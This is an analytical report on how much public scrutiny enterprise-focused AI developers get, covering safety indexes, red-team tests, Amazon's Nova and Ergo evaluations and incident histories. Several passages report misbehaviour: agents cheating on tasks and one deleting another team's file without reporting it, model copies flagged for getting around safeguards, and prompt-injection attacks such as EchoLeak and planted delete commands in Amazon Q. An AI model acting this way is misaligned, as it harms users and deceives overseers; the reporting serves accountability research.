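The study doesn't suggest that enterprise-focused developers generally disclose less about their promises. Microsoft scored almost as high as Google, which had 77%, Amazon tied with Meta, and Apple, which sells mainly to consumers, came last. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, was a better predictor of scores. Its six members, including Amazon and Microsoft, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

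Cohere's low score makes a clean record less informative. Cohere scored lower because it published less evidence of what it had done, not because it had promised less, since all the signatories made roughly the same promises. Critics therefore had less to compare with its promises.

### Which companies the safety indexes cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most detailed public assessments of how AI companies handle safety. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index's Summer 2026 edition grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere.

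The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, as ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether they were still investing in frontier models, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Choosing by capability makes sense for an organisation concerned with extreme risks, because the most capable models are the most likely to pose them. But it also means that a company can avoid a bad grade because its models are weaker, even if it takes less care over them.

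A graded company gets a lot of scrutiny. Seven experts assess it on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, news investigations and a 35-question survey. The latest edition added an indicator for how each company responded to major safety incidents. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, so critics can now hold them to their public answers, but there are no such answers from Microsoft, Amazon or Cohere.

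Two policy changes in February 2026 show the difference. Anthropic revised its safety policy and retreated from a pledge to pause development. The index reports the retreat, recommends that Anthropic reverse it and quotes reviewers who accuse leading companies of moving the goalposts. In the same month, Microsoft loosened its schedule for testing its models for dangerous abilities. The index has no entry for Microsoft, so its reviewers had no place to criticise the change.

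Although a weaker pledge to pause is a more serious change than a looser testing schedule, the two cases still support the explanation that developers selling to businesses get less scrutiny. Both companies published their new policies, so anyone could have compared them with the old ones, but readers of Microsoft's policy had to make that comparison themselves.

Other trackers fill only part of the gap. SaferAI has scored the frameworks of all three companies, but its scores are based on what the companies wrote. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that assesses how developers try to prevent catastrophic risks, was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. A companion site that examines companies' safety claims stopped updating two weeks earlier, so neither site can have recorded a lapse at any company in 2026.

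If Ergo or a future Cohere model ranks high enough on Arena, the institute's rule would add its developer to the index. That developer's record might then grow within months, because reviewers would start examining practices that had existed for years.

### IBM, Mistral and Anthropic

Comparing other companies with many business customers helps separate the effect of the customer from other causes. IBM sells almost entirely to organisations and has been unusually open about its models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and how people use it. IBM came first in the 2025 edition with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Amazon scored 39, close to the average.

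Business customers may encourage this kind of openness, since a bank's lawyers want to know where the training data came from. But such customers don't guarantee it, since Amazon has them too. A company can also be open about its models and still score poorly in other areas. In the White House study, IBM earned six of the seven points for public reporting, but none for red-teaming, protecting weights or rewarding people who report flaws.

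IBM publishes a great deal, and METR's public index shows that it fell short of its Seoul promise to publish a framework, yet the Future of Life Institute does not grade it. Few critics seem to be examining the documents IBM publishes. This weakens the idea that enterprise-focused developers avoid criticism simply because they publish little.

Mistral and Anthropic both earn much of their revenue from businesses, and the institute grades both. Of the nine companies graded, Anthropic scored highest, with the equivalent of a C+, and Mistral scored lowest, with an F. Mistral had published no safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks. Selling to businesses therefore doesn't reliably make a developer careful, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Mistral's grade also shows that a review can reveal shortcomings at a business-oriented developer that would normally attract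 less attention than OpenAI.

Anthropic is a difficult case for the view that having business customers keeps a developer out of the public record. It had the third most incidents of any private company in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, behind OpenAI and TikTok, and reviewers criticised its weaker pause pledge and its military work. It also scored 80% in the White House study, so it has given critics plenty to check. Its record is long partly because it makes many specific promises, publishes what it finds and builds some of the most capable models.

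However, Anthropic is an imperfect comparison for Cohere because it also offers a popular public chatbot. If it sold only to companies, some of its incidents would not have happened or would have stayed private. There is a hint of this in the database titles from May to July 2026, eleven of which named OpenAI or its products and only one of which named Claude. Far fewer members of the public used Anthropic's chatbot than OpenAI's, which may explain much of that difference.

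A company's incident count seems to depend heavily on how many members of the public use its products, which is why Amazon and Microsoft rank high. Scrutiny of its safety commitments seems to depend more on how capable its models are and how prominently it talks about safety, which is why reviewers study Anthropic's policy closely and leave Microsoft's out of their index. Cohere has had neither a large public audience nor a leading model, so it would probably have a short record of incidents and broken commitments even if its conduct were only average.

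Cohere's plan to build frontier models could provide a better test. If it succeeds and still offers no public chatbot, its models will be as capable as those of the companies that reviewers now grade, but its customers will remain mostly out of public view. If criticism of its commitments then rose sharply without a similar rise in incidents, that would suggest that reviewers focus on companies with capable models, while recorded incidents come mainly from public use.

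## Tests of the models and the risks the companies take

Incident databases and safety indexes depend on who is watching a company. A standard test avoids much of this problem because the tester examines every model in the same way. For example, a tester can send the same 1,000 dangerous requests to a famous model and an obscure one, and record the harmful answers from each.

Suppose one model gives 50 harmful answers and the other gives 20, but the tester's grading software misses a tenth of each model's harmful answers. The tester records 45 and 18. Both counts are too low, but their ratio is still 2.5 because the software detects the same share for both models. News reports rarely detect the same share of different companies' lapses.

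A test of a model measures how often the model misbehaves, so it can't show whether the developer kept a promise. It may also miss what happens in a customer's installation, where the filters may differ from those on the developer's own service. The main weakness is that testers have to choose which models to test, and they often choose famous ones.

### Which models outsiders test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans from AI models. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) says that the GAO chose those four platforms because usage statistics showed they were the most popular. Investigators got around the safeguards on all four, as Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026). Each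 platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid.

GAO chose platforms by popularity, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what most people can get from AI. But this meant that it tested no platform from Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere, so its tests could not show whether a Cohere model, for example, would have produced a plan in one hour.

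FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, also started with four models when it launched a security leaderboard in July 2026. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could get past the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, but Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude failed GAO's test but passed FAR.AI's, probably because the testers wanted different kinds of help and may have used different versions. Comparing a Nova score from one test with a ChatGPT score from another would be misleading for the same reasons.

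Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December 2026, covers many more models, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent with instructions to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rates of cheating:

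| Model or group | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weights models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Consumer-facing developers' results span almost the whole range, so calling a company safer than consumer-facing developers in general would mean little. For example, if an Amazon agent cheated in 20% of runs, it would be far worse than OpenAI's best and far better than xAI's.

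Gray Swan and Faisal mainly highlight results from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nvidia, which sells its AI mainly to other companies, is an exception. Gray Swan tests whether an attacker can control an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. In a version that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, while Google's newest models were among the most resistant. One model can't represent every developer that sells mainly to businesses, but the result suggests that business customers don't always get the stronger safeguards they might expect.

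The broadest direct comparison may be the Safety Index of 56 models that Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines five tests of whether models refuse requests for help with serious harms, such as weapons and child abuse, while still answering similar but harmless questions. A model that refused everything would therefore not get the top score. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weights models itself without safety filters, as a determined attacker would.

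Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop the list of business risks that accompanies the index. The list includes bias, but the index leaves it out for now because the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Cohere considers discrimination one of the most serious risks of its models, so it could score well on the index without showing that it had controlled that risk. It could also score badly because of harms that it considers unlikely among its customers.

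Safety testing was already patchy in 2024. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran the same five safety benchmarks on 24 models and noted that no mechanism ensured major models were tested this way. They cited a review of 102 safety benchmarks, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

Independent tests have not yet shown whether enterprise-focused developers' models resist misuse better than others. GAO and FAR.AI left out the three companies, and a company's absence from their results should not count in its favour.

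### Amazon's evaluations of Nova

Amazon has published tests of at least two of its Nova models against the weapons, cyberattack and AI research thresholds in its safety framework. Krishna and colleagues reported on Nova Premier in July 2025, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covered a newer model. Both teams work for Amazon, and each concluded that the model it tested was safe to release.

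| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP-Bio) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons (WMDP-Chem) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding the error in a laboratory procedure (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
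| Hacking challenges with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Both newer models did better on the virology test than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with access to the internet. This doesn't mean the models could replace a virologist, who also has to do the physical work. The hacking scores are much lower. Without guidance, Nova Premier solved one of the 40 challenges in Cybench, and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four.

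The most worrying result came from Nemesys Insights, the outside company that reviewed weapons risks. It gave Nova Premier 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Nova Premier refused 17% outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate on prompts of that kind at 61%.

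The experts scored the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

Amazon may still have followed its own rules in releasing the model, because answering questions well is not enough to cross the threshold. But under those rules, a model can answer most of the prompts that experts want it to refuse and still stay below the threshold. If OpenAI had published the same figure for ChatGPT, it would probably have made headlines.

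Nemesys ran a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants, and found that the model stayed below the overall weapons threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics. Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold or how much the new filters helped.

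Amazon's own security teams assessed whether Nova Premier could help with cyberattacks. They asked it to write malware that could evade detection and to look for undiscovered vulnerabilities in open-source software, and they judged its safeguards adequate. Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite by connecting an agent to simulated company networks. The model was strong on the theory but did not give moderately skilled attackers enough help to find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. Neither model's report names an outside reviewer for cyber risks.

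Amazon's safeguards make some of these results hard to interpret. In one Cybench challenge, Nova Premier recognised the weakness and outlined an attack, but Amazon's filters blocked the model before it wrote the final code. Amazon suggests that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, kept the model from finishing other attacks. If so, the low scores partly measure the safeguards, and someone who removed them might get better results. Customers can't easily remove Nova's safeguards while Amazon runs the model, but they could do so with a model they had downloaded.

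METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, raised a similar concern. Filters had been active during some of Nova Premier's simulations, so METR advised Amazon to repeat some of them without filters in case the filters had hidden the model's abilities. It still agreed that Nova Premier was below the AI research threshold. METR checked the model's attempts at six research engineering tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution. It also agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold, but it based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, so it partly relied on Amazon having tested the model properly.

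Amazon also ran several copies of Nova Premier together in simulated research projects and looked for unsafe behaviour, such as getting around safeguards. Other AI models judged the results and flagged 32.2% of the copies, compared with 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and found that none crossed its thresholds. The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite gives no comparable figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate kept rising.

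### When Amazon published its results

Customers could use a version of Nova 2.0 Lite for about two months before they could read about the radiological result. A custom version of the model powers Nova Act, a tool for building agents. Krishna and colleagues cite an announcement of Nova Act's general release that they consulted on 2 December 2025, and they dated their full evaluation 27 January 2026.

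Despite the delay, Amazon may have kept its promise to publish information about its safety evaluation at launch. A short summary in a launch document might be enough, and Amazon had already published a technical report on the Nova 2 family in 2025. The Nova Premier evaluation also came after a separate technical report and model card. But a summary at launch gives outsiders much less to check than a full evaluation.

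Amazon promised in January 2026 to publish safety reports on other new Nova models as they become generally available. Red Hat lists four models in the Nova 2 family: Lite, Pro, Sonic and Omni. Outsiders can check whether Amazon keeps its promise by comparing each model's launch date with the date of its report. The results for Lite would not be enough to show that a more capable model, or one that handles sound or images differently, is safe.

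### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Cohere's Command

MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before it answers. Microsoft has committed in its framework to publish a risk rating for each frontier model, which readers would expect to find in the model card or technical paper. But a rating such as "medium risk" would be less informative than Amazon's evaluations of Nova, because it wouldn't show how many dangerous prompts the model answered, whether the filters were on, or whether anyone outside Microsoft agreed with the rating.

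Many of Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models, so tests of those models may be a better guide to the AI that Microsoft sells than tests of MAI-Thinking-1 would be. But testers list the results under OpenAI's name, so a bad result counts against OpenAI even though Microsoft profits from selling the same model.

Cohere compares its Command models with its own earlier ones, which makes them harder to compare with other developers' models. A new Command model that answered 30% of dangerous requests would pass if the previous one had also answered 30%, even if a rival's model answered only 3%. Outsiders could see this difference only if Cohere published results from a test that other developers also use.

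Amazon's radiological result also weakens Cohere's reasons for leaving such weapons out of its framework. Cohere argued that research on these risks was immature, but Amazon commissioned a large study and found an effect that it considered worth fixing. Cohere's Command models might not have the same problem, since models differ and Cohere's customers are mostly businesses, but Cohere can't know that without testing them.

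### Ergo and the problem of open weights

Amazon's Ergo is the hardest model to reconcile with the view that enterprise-focused developers take fewer risks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and is the first open-weights model that Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Anyone can download it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

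Amazon published a comparison with other models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives six of them:

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
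| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

Ergo outscored GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation, on all 12 benchmarks. On DeepSWE and AutomationBench it also narrowly beat two current closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It did much worse than those two models on scientific research and very long tasks. Amazon ran many of the tests itself, but the AutomationBench scores come from an independent leaderboard.

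None of the 12 benchmarks is a safety test. It is unclear whether Amazon published a severe-risk evaluation of Ergo at launch, though its framework promises at least some information about one. The Nova evaluations can't substitute for it because they cover different models. An eight-week wait for a full evaluation would matter much more this time, because by then any number of people could have copies that Amazon can't change.

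Amazon could respond to the radiological result by adding filters to Nova 2.0 Lite because customers' prompts pass through its systems. If researchers found the same problem in Ergo, Amazon could add filters on Bedrock and release a safer version, but people could keep using the old copies. They could also retrain Ergo to refuse fewer requests. A useful evaluation would therefore have to test Ergo without filters and after someone had tried to remove its safety training.

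Amazon could reasonably reply that Ergo gives attackers little they did not already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, and Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds count only the help a model gives beyond existing public tools. This argument is fairly strong for Ergo's general abilities, but coding and office tests can't show which model gives better help with a weapon, because the two developers may have used different training data and taught their models to refuse different things. If every developer uses the last open release to justify its own, the risk they all accept could also keep rising.

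Ergo's size limits misuse for now. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Amazon has also optimised the model for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, was unsure how easily companies could run it elsewhere at first. A criminal group or a government could still rent suitable machines, and others may produce smaller versions.

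### Four kinds of risk

A release is riskier if the model is more capable, more people can use it, or the developer allows less time to find problems beforehand or can't undo the release. Amazon's situation has changed in all four respects since 2025.

| | Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Solved few hacking challenges and could not automate AI research | Ahead of GPT-5.5 on every test that Amazon reported, but mostly behind the current frontier |
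| Who can reach it | Customers using Amazon's services | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Speed of release | Amazon could keep testing and adding filters after launch | Hosted access and downloadable weights arrived together |
| Whether Amazon can undo it | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the model | Only on its own services |

A model's capability limits how much harm it can do. By this measure, the leading consumer-facing developers still take more risk than Amazon. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57 on a general index from October 2026, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, scored 46. Ergo had not yet been released, but its results against Kimi suggest it would have scored below the leaders.

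OpenAI's models also reach far more people than Amazon's or Cohere's. A rare failure in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can hurt many people, while Cohere's private installations probably expose far fewer people to harm. Ergo falls between these two because few people will run it at home, but Amazon can't choose who does.

Speed matters because a developer can fix some problems only before release. When Artificial Analysis tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, people could already use the model, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. A gap like that gives a developer time to watch for misuse and hold the weights back if something goes wrong. Amazon gave up that chance by releasing Ergo's weights at the same time as it launched the model on Bedrock. It may have tested Ergo for a long time beforehand, but wider use often reveals problems that a company's own testers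 missed.

Ergo compares worst with ChatGPT on whether the developer can undo a release. If a tester finds that GPT-6 Astra helps people make a weapon, OpenAI can block the requests or withdraw the model within hours. Amazon can't do either for downloaded copies of Ergo. Cohere's private installations are in between, because Cohere knows which customers have the software and can ask them to update it, but it may not be able to tell whether they have.

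The fewer-risks explanation fit Amazon much better in 2025 than it does now. Amazon's own models were then weak at the most dangerous tasks, and the company could correct them after release. The low risk came more from the models' limited ability and controlled access to them than from unusually strong safeguards, as Nova Premier's answers to the biology prompts showed.

The change is smaller at Microsoft and Cohere. Microsoft has started to build its own reasoning models after years of relying mainly on OpenAI's, so it now makes more of the decisions about what is safe to release. It can still withdraw models it hosts. Cohere still has no public chatbot, and its models have probably carried less risk than OpenAI's because they are less capable and fewer people can use them. If Cohere uses its new funding to build frontier models, limited capability will no longer reduce their risk.

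## Documented lapses at Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere

Unlike tests of a model's behavior, individual cases show what a company does when it learns that something has gone wrong. Most of the documented cases at these three companies involve Microsoft. Some are not clear lapses, because the company disputes what happened or had never made a specific promise.

### The gap in Copilot's audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a business assistant that can read and summarise an employee's files. When it opens a file, it should leave an entry in the company's audit log, which records who looked at what. Companies use these logs to catch staff who take files to a competitor. A hospital may need them to prove that it controls access to patients' records.

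On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. He was trying to trigger the log to test a feature that Pistachio was developing. He then found that he could create the gap on purpose, and he reported it to Microsoft immediately, according to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

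Korman says Microsoft didn't follow its published guide to handling such reports. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft still listed the report as a problem it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from 18 August.

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number, which would put it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that security teams watch. Microsoft first replied that it issues these numbers when customers need to take action. It later explained that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

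On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw. He published an account himself about six weeks after reporting it. He then learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier and that Microsoft had not fixed it.

Microsoft gave its own account a year later in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The report doesn't name the researchers, but its description matches Korman's. Microsoft had a separate logging system that captured the missing activity, and the company analysed over 90 million security logs to identify which customers the flaw might have affected. It found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

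This is useful evidence, and few companies publish as much about a fault. But a log can record that an employee opened a client list, but not whether the employee meant to steal it. Microsoft doesn't say how far back it searched, which matters if the gap had existed for at least a year. It also calls the issue "novel", which is hard to reconcile with Bargury's earlier disclosure.

An incomplete log can also cause problems when nobody has exploited it. A hospital that has to show who read a patient's file can't do so if entries are missing, and it won't know to check other records unless someone tells it about the gap. Microsoft's contractual duty to report breaches of personal data may not cover a missing log entry. In its report, Microsoft does not mention contacting any customers after the investigation.

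The public record of this case depends heavily on Korman, and it might not exist if he had kept quiet. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1218*, had only one report attached, Pistachio's own post. In the trade press, Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* gives Microsoft's silence as Korman's reason for going public. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* calls the flaw "critical", the rating that Microsoft had decided against. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case in an international incident monitor.

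### The test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. On 23 November a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). The complaint attracted little attention until the following February.

Microsoft presented the new Bing to the American press on 7 February 2023. Within two weeks, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had published an account of a long conversation with the chatbot that left him "deeply unsettled", and Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI had privately warned Microsoft about the risks of launching it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

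People found the Indian complaints only then. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to them, according to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. Microsoft confirmed the tests and said it had been trying out a chat feature based on "earlier models" for more than a year, according to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*. Semafor argued that Microsoft had fallen short of its own transparency principle by not disclosing the tests at first.

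Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft said the companies had set up this process in 2021 and had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates the submission to 26 October 2023.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the *New York Times* a different account, based on what he had heard. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval before the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. In the same article, which the NZ Herald republished, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw,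 denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

By April 2026, Microsoft had reversed that denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation. The magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey had also found that Microsoft tested the model without the board's approval and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his own directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

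The evidence that Microsoft skipped the review is therefore fairly strong, although Kokotajlo's part of it was second-hand. It is less clear that Microsoft broke a public promise, because it did not describe the board to the British government until almost a year after the test. Microsoft at least failed to follow an internal safety practice that it later presented as evidence of its care. In that submission, Microsoft mentioned the review of GPT-4 but apparently not the test that came before it.

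The case reached the public through a campaign about OpenAI. Kokotajlo belonged to a group of current and former employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint in the article was about something Microsoft had done, the Bing test. It also noted Microsoft's denial and said readers looking for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. Microsoft later withdrew the denial, which had made the group's best example look weak.

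### Copilot Designer and EchoLeak

In late 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones tested Copilot Designer, a public image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his spare time. He found that it could produce violent and sexualised images, including some in response to fairly harmless requests. He raised the problem inside Microsoft and then wrote to politicians. In March 2024 he sent letters to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and told his story to CNBC.

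Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and raise the app's age rating. Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for employees' concerns, and it blocked some of the prompts after the story appeared. Jones's complaint took about three months to become public, even though anyone could have used the product and seen similar images.

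Microsoft now builds its own image models and publishes more about how it tests them. Before it launched MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand. Microsoft says "only a very small number" were potentially harmful and that the filters blocked all sexualised content involving children. It doesn't say how many images were potentially harmful, so outsiders can't compare the new model with the one Jones tested.

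EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for businesses. Aim Security found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak information from the recipient's files. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

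Unlike the audit-log gap, EchoLeak received a critical rating and a CVE number. Customers didn't have to install anything in either case, so the rating seems to be why only EchoLeak got a CVE number. Microsoft assigns the rating itself, which gives it a lot of influence over whether customers hear about a fault.

This type of attack is hard to rule out. An assistant normally has the same access to files as the person using it, so anyone who can slip instructions into what it reads may be able to misuse that access. Microsoft says it now designs its systems assuming that some of these attacks will succeed, and tries to limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can open and asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

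### Amazon Q and the AWS interruption

In July 2025 an intruder altered Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor, adding instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version without noticing. The intruder then told the technology news site 404 Media about it, apparently to embarrass Amazon over its security. Amazon replaced the extension, published a security bulletin and said the incident had not affected customers' resources. An error in the planted code had stopped it from working.

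Amazon's statement about its customers may well be right, but luck played a part. The checks that should have stopped a stranger's code from reaching customers failed, and they would also have failed if the code had worked.

The other Amazon case is more disputed. The *Financial Times*, citing Amazon employees, reported in February 2026 that an AWS service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Amazon blamed human error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one part of China.

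Both accounts could be true. The agent may have made a bad decision, and tighter permissions might have stopped it from doing damage. But if a company classes a failure like this as human error, it won't enter the public record as an AI incident unless an employee objects.

### The few cases at Cohere

There is much less to report about Cohere. Its best-known case is a copyright lawsuit that a group of news and magazine publishers filed in New York in February 2025. They accused Cohere of copying their articles and of letting its models invent articles and attribute them to real publications. Cohere called the lawsuit frivolous.

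The invented articles are closer to a safety problem than the copying, because they could mislead readers. But these are one side's allegations and don't show that Cohere broke a safety commitment. No case at Cohere resembles the audit-log gap or the Indian test, where outsiders or employees described a specific failure and the company later confirmed much of it.

Cohere may have had fewer failures, but the people who exposed Microsoft's would also have found Cohere's harder to expose. Korman could test Microsoft 365 Copilot because thousands of ordinary companies can buy it. He would have faced closed private installations at Cohere and a ban on benchmarking its hosted service. Cohere also has far fewer employees who might talk to a reporter.

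### How the cases became public

| Case | Promise or practice involved | Who found it | Time to become public | Were customers told? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit logs (Microsoft, 2025) | Complete audit logs and Microsoft's guide to handling reports | Security researchers | Six weeks after Korman's report, and about a year after Bargury's | No | Fixed the gap and later said it found no evidence of harm |
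| GPT-4 test in India (Microsoft, 2022) | Review by the joint safety board | Users noticed the behaviour, and OpenAI employees heard about the missing approval | About three months for the test and a year and a half for the missing approval | Apparently not | Denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it |
| Bing chatbot launch (Microsoft, 2023) | Microsoft's responsible AI principles | Users and reporters | Days | Yes, through public statements | Tried to reassure the public |
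| Copilot Designer (Microsoft, 2023–24) | Filters against harmful images | A Microsoft engineer | About three months | Not with the warning the engineer wanted | Pointed to internal channels and later blocked some prompts |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft, 2025) | Protection of customers' files | Aim Security | About five months | Yes, after the fix | Fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers |
| Amazon Q extension (2025) | Checks on code before release | The intruder revealed it | About a week | Yes, in a security bulletin | Replaced the extension and said no customer resources were affected |
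| AWS interruption (2025) | Limits on changes to live systems | Amazon employees | About two months | Unclear | Blamed human error |
| Publishers' lawsuit (Cohere, 2025) | No specific safety promise | The publishers | When they sued | Not applicable | Called the lawsuit frivolous |

None of the companies in these cases found the problem and announced it unprompted. Employees and security researchers made most of the discoveries. Employees also uncovered a large share of the corporate frauds that economists have studied. Reporters usually got involved later, when somebody brought them a story.

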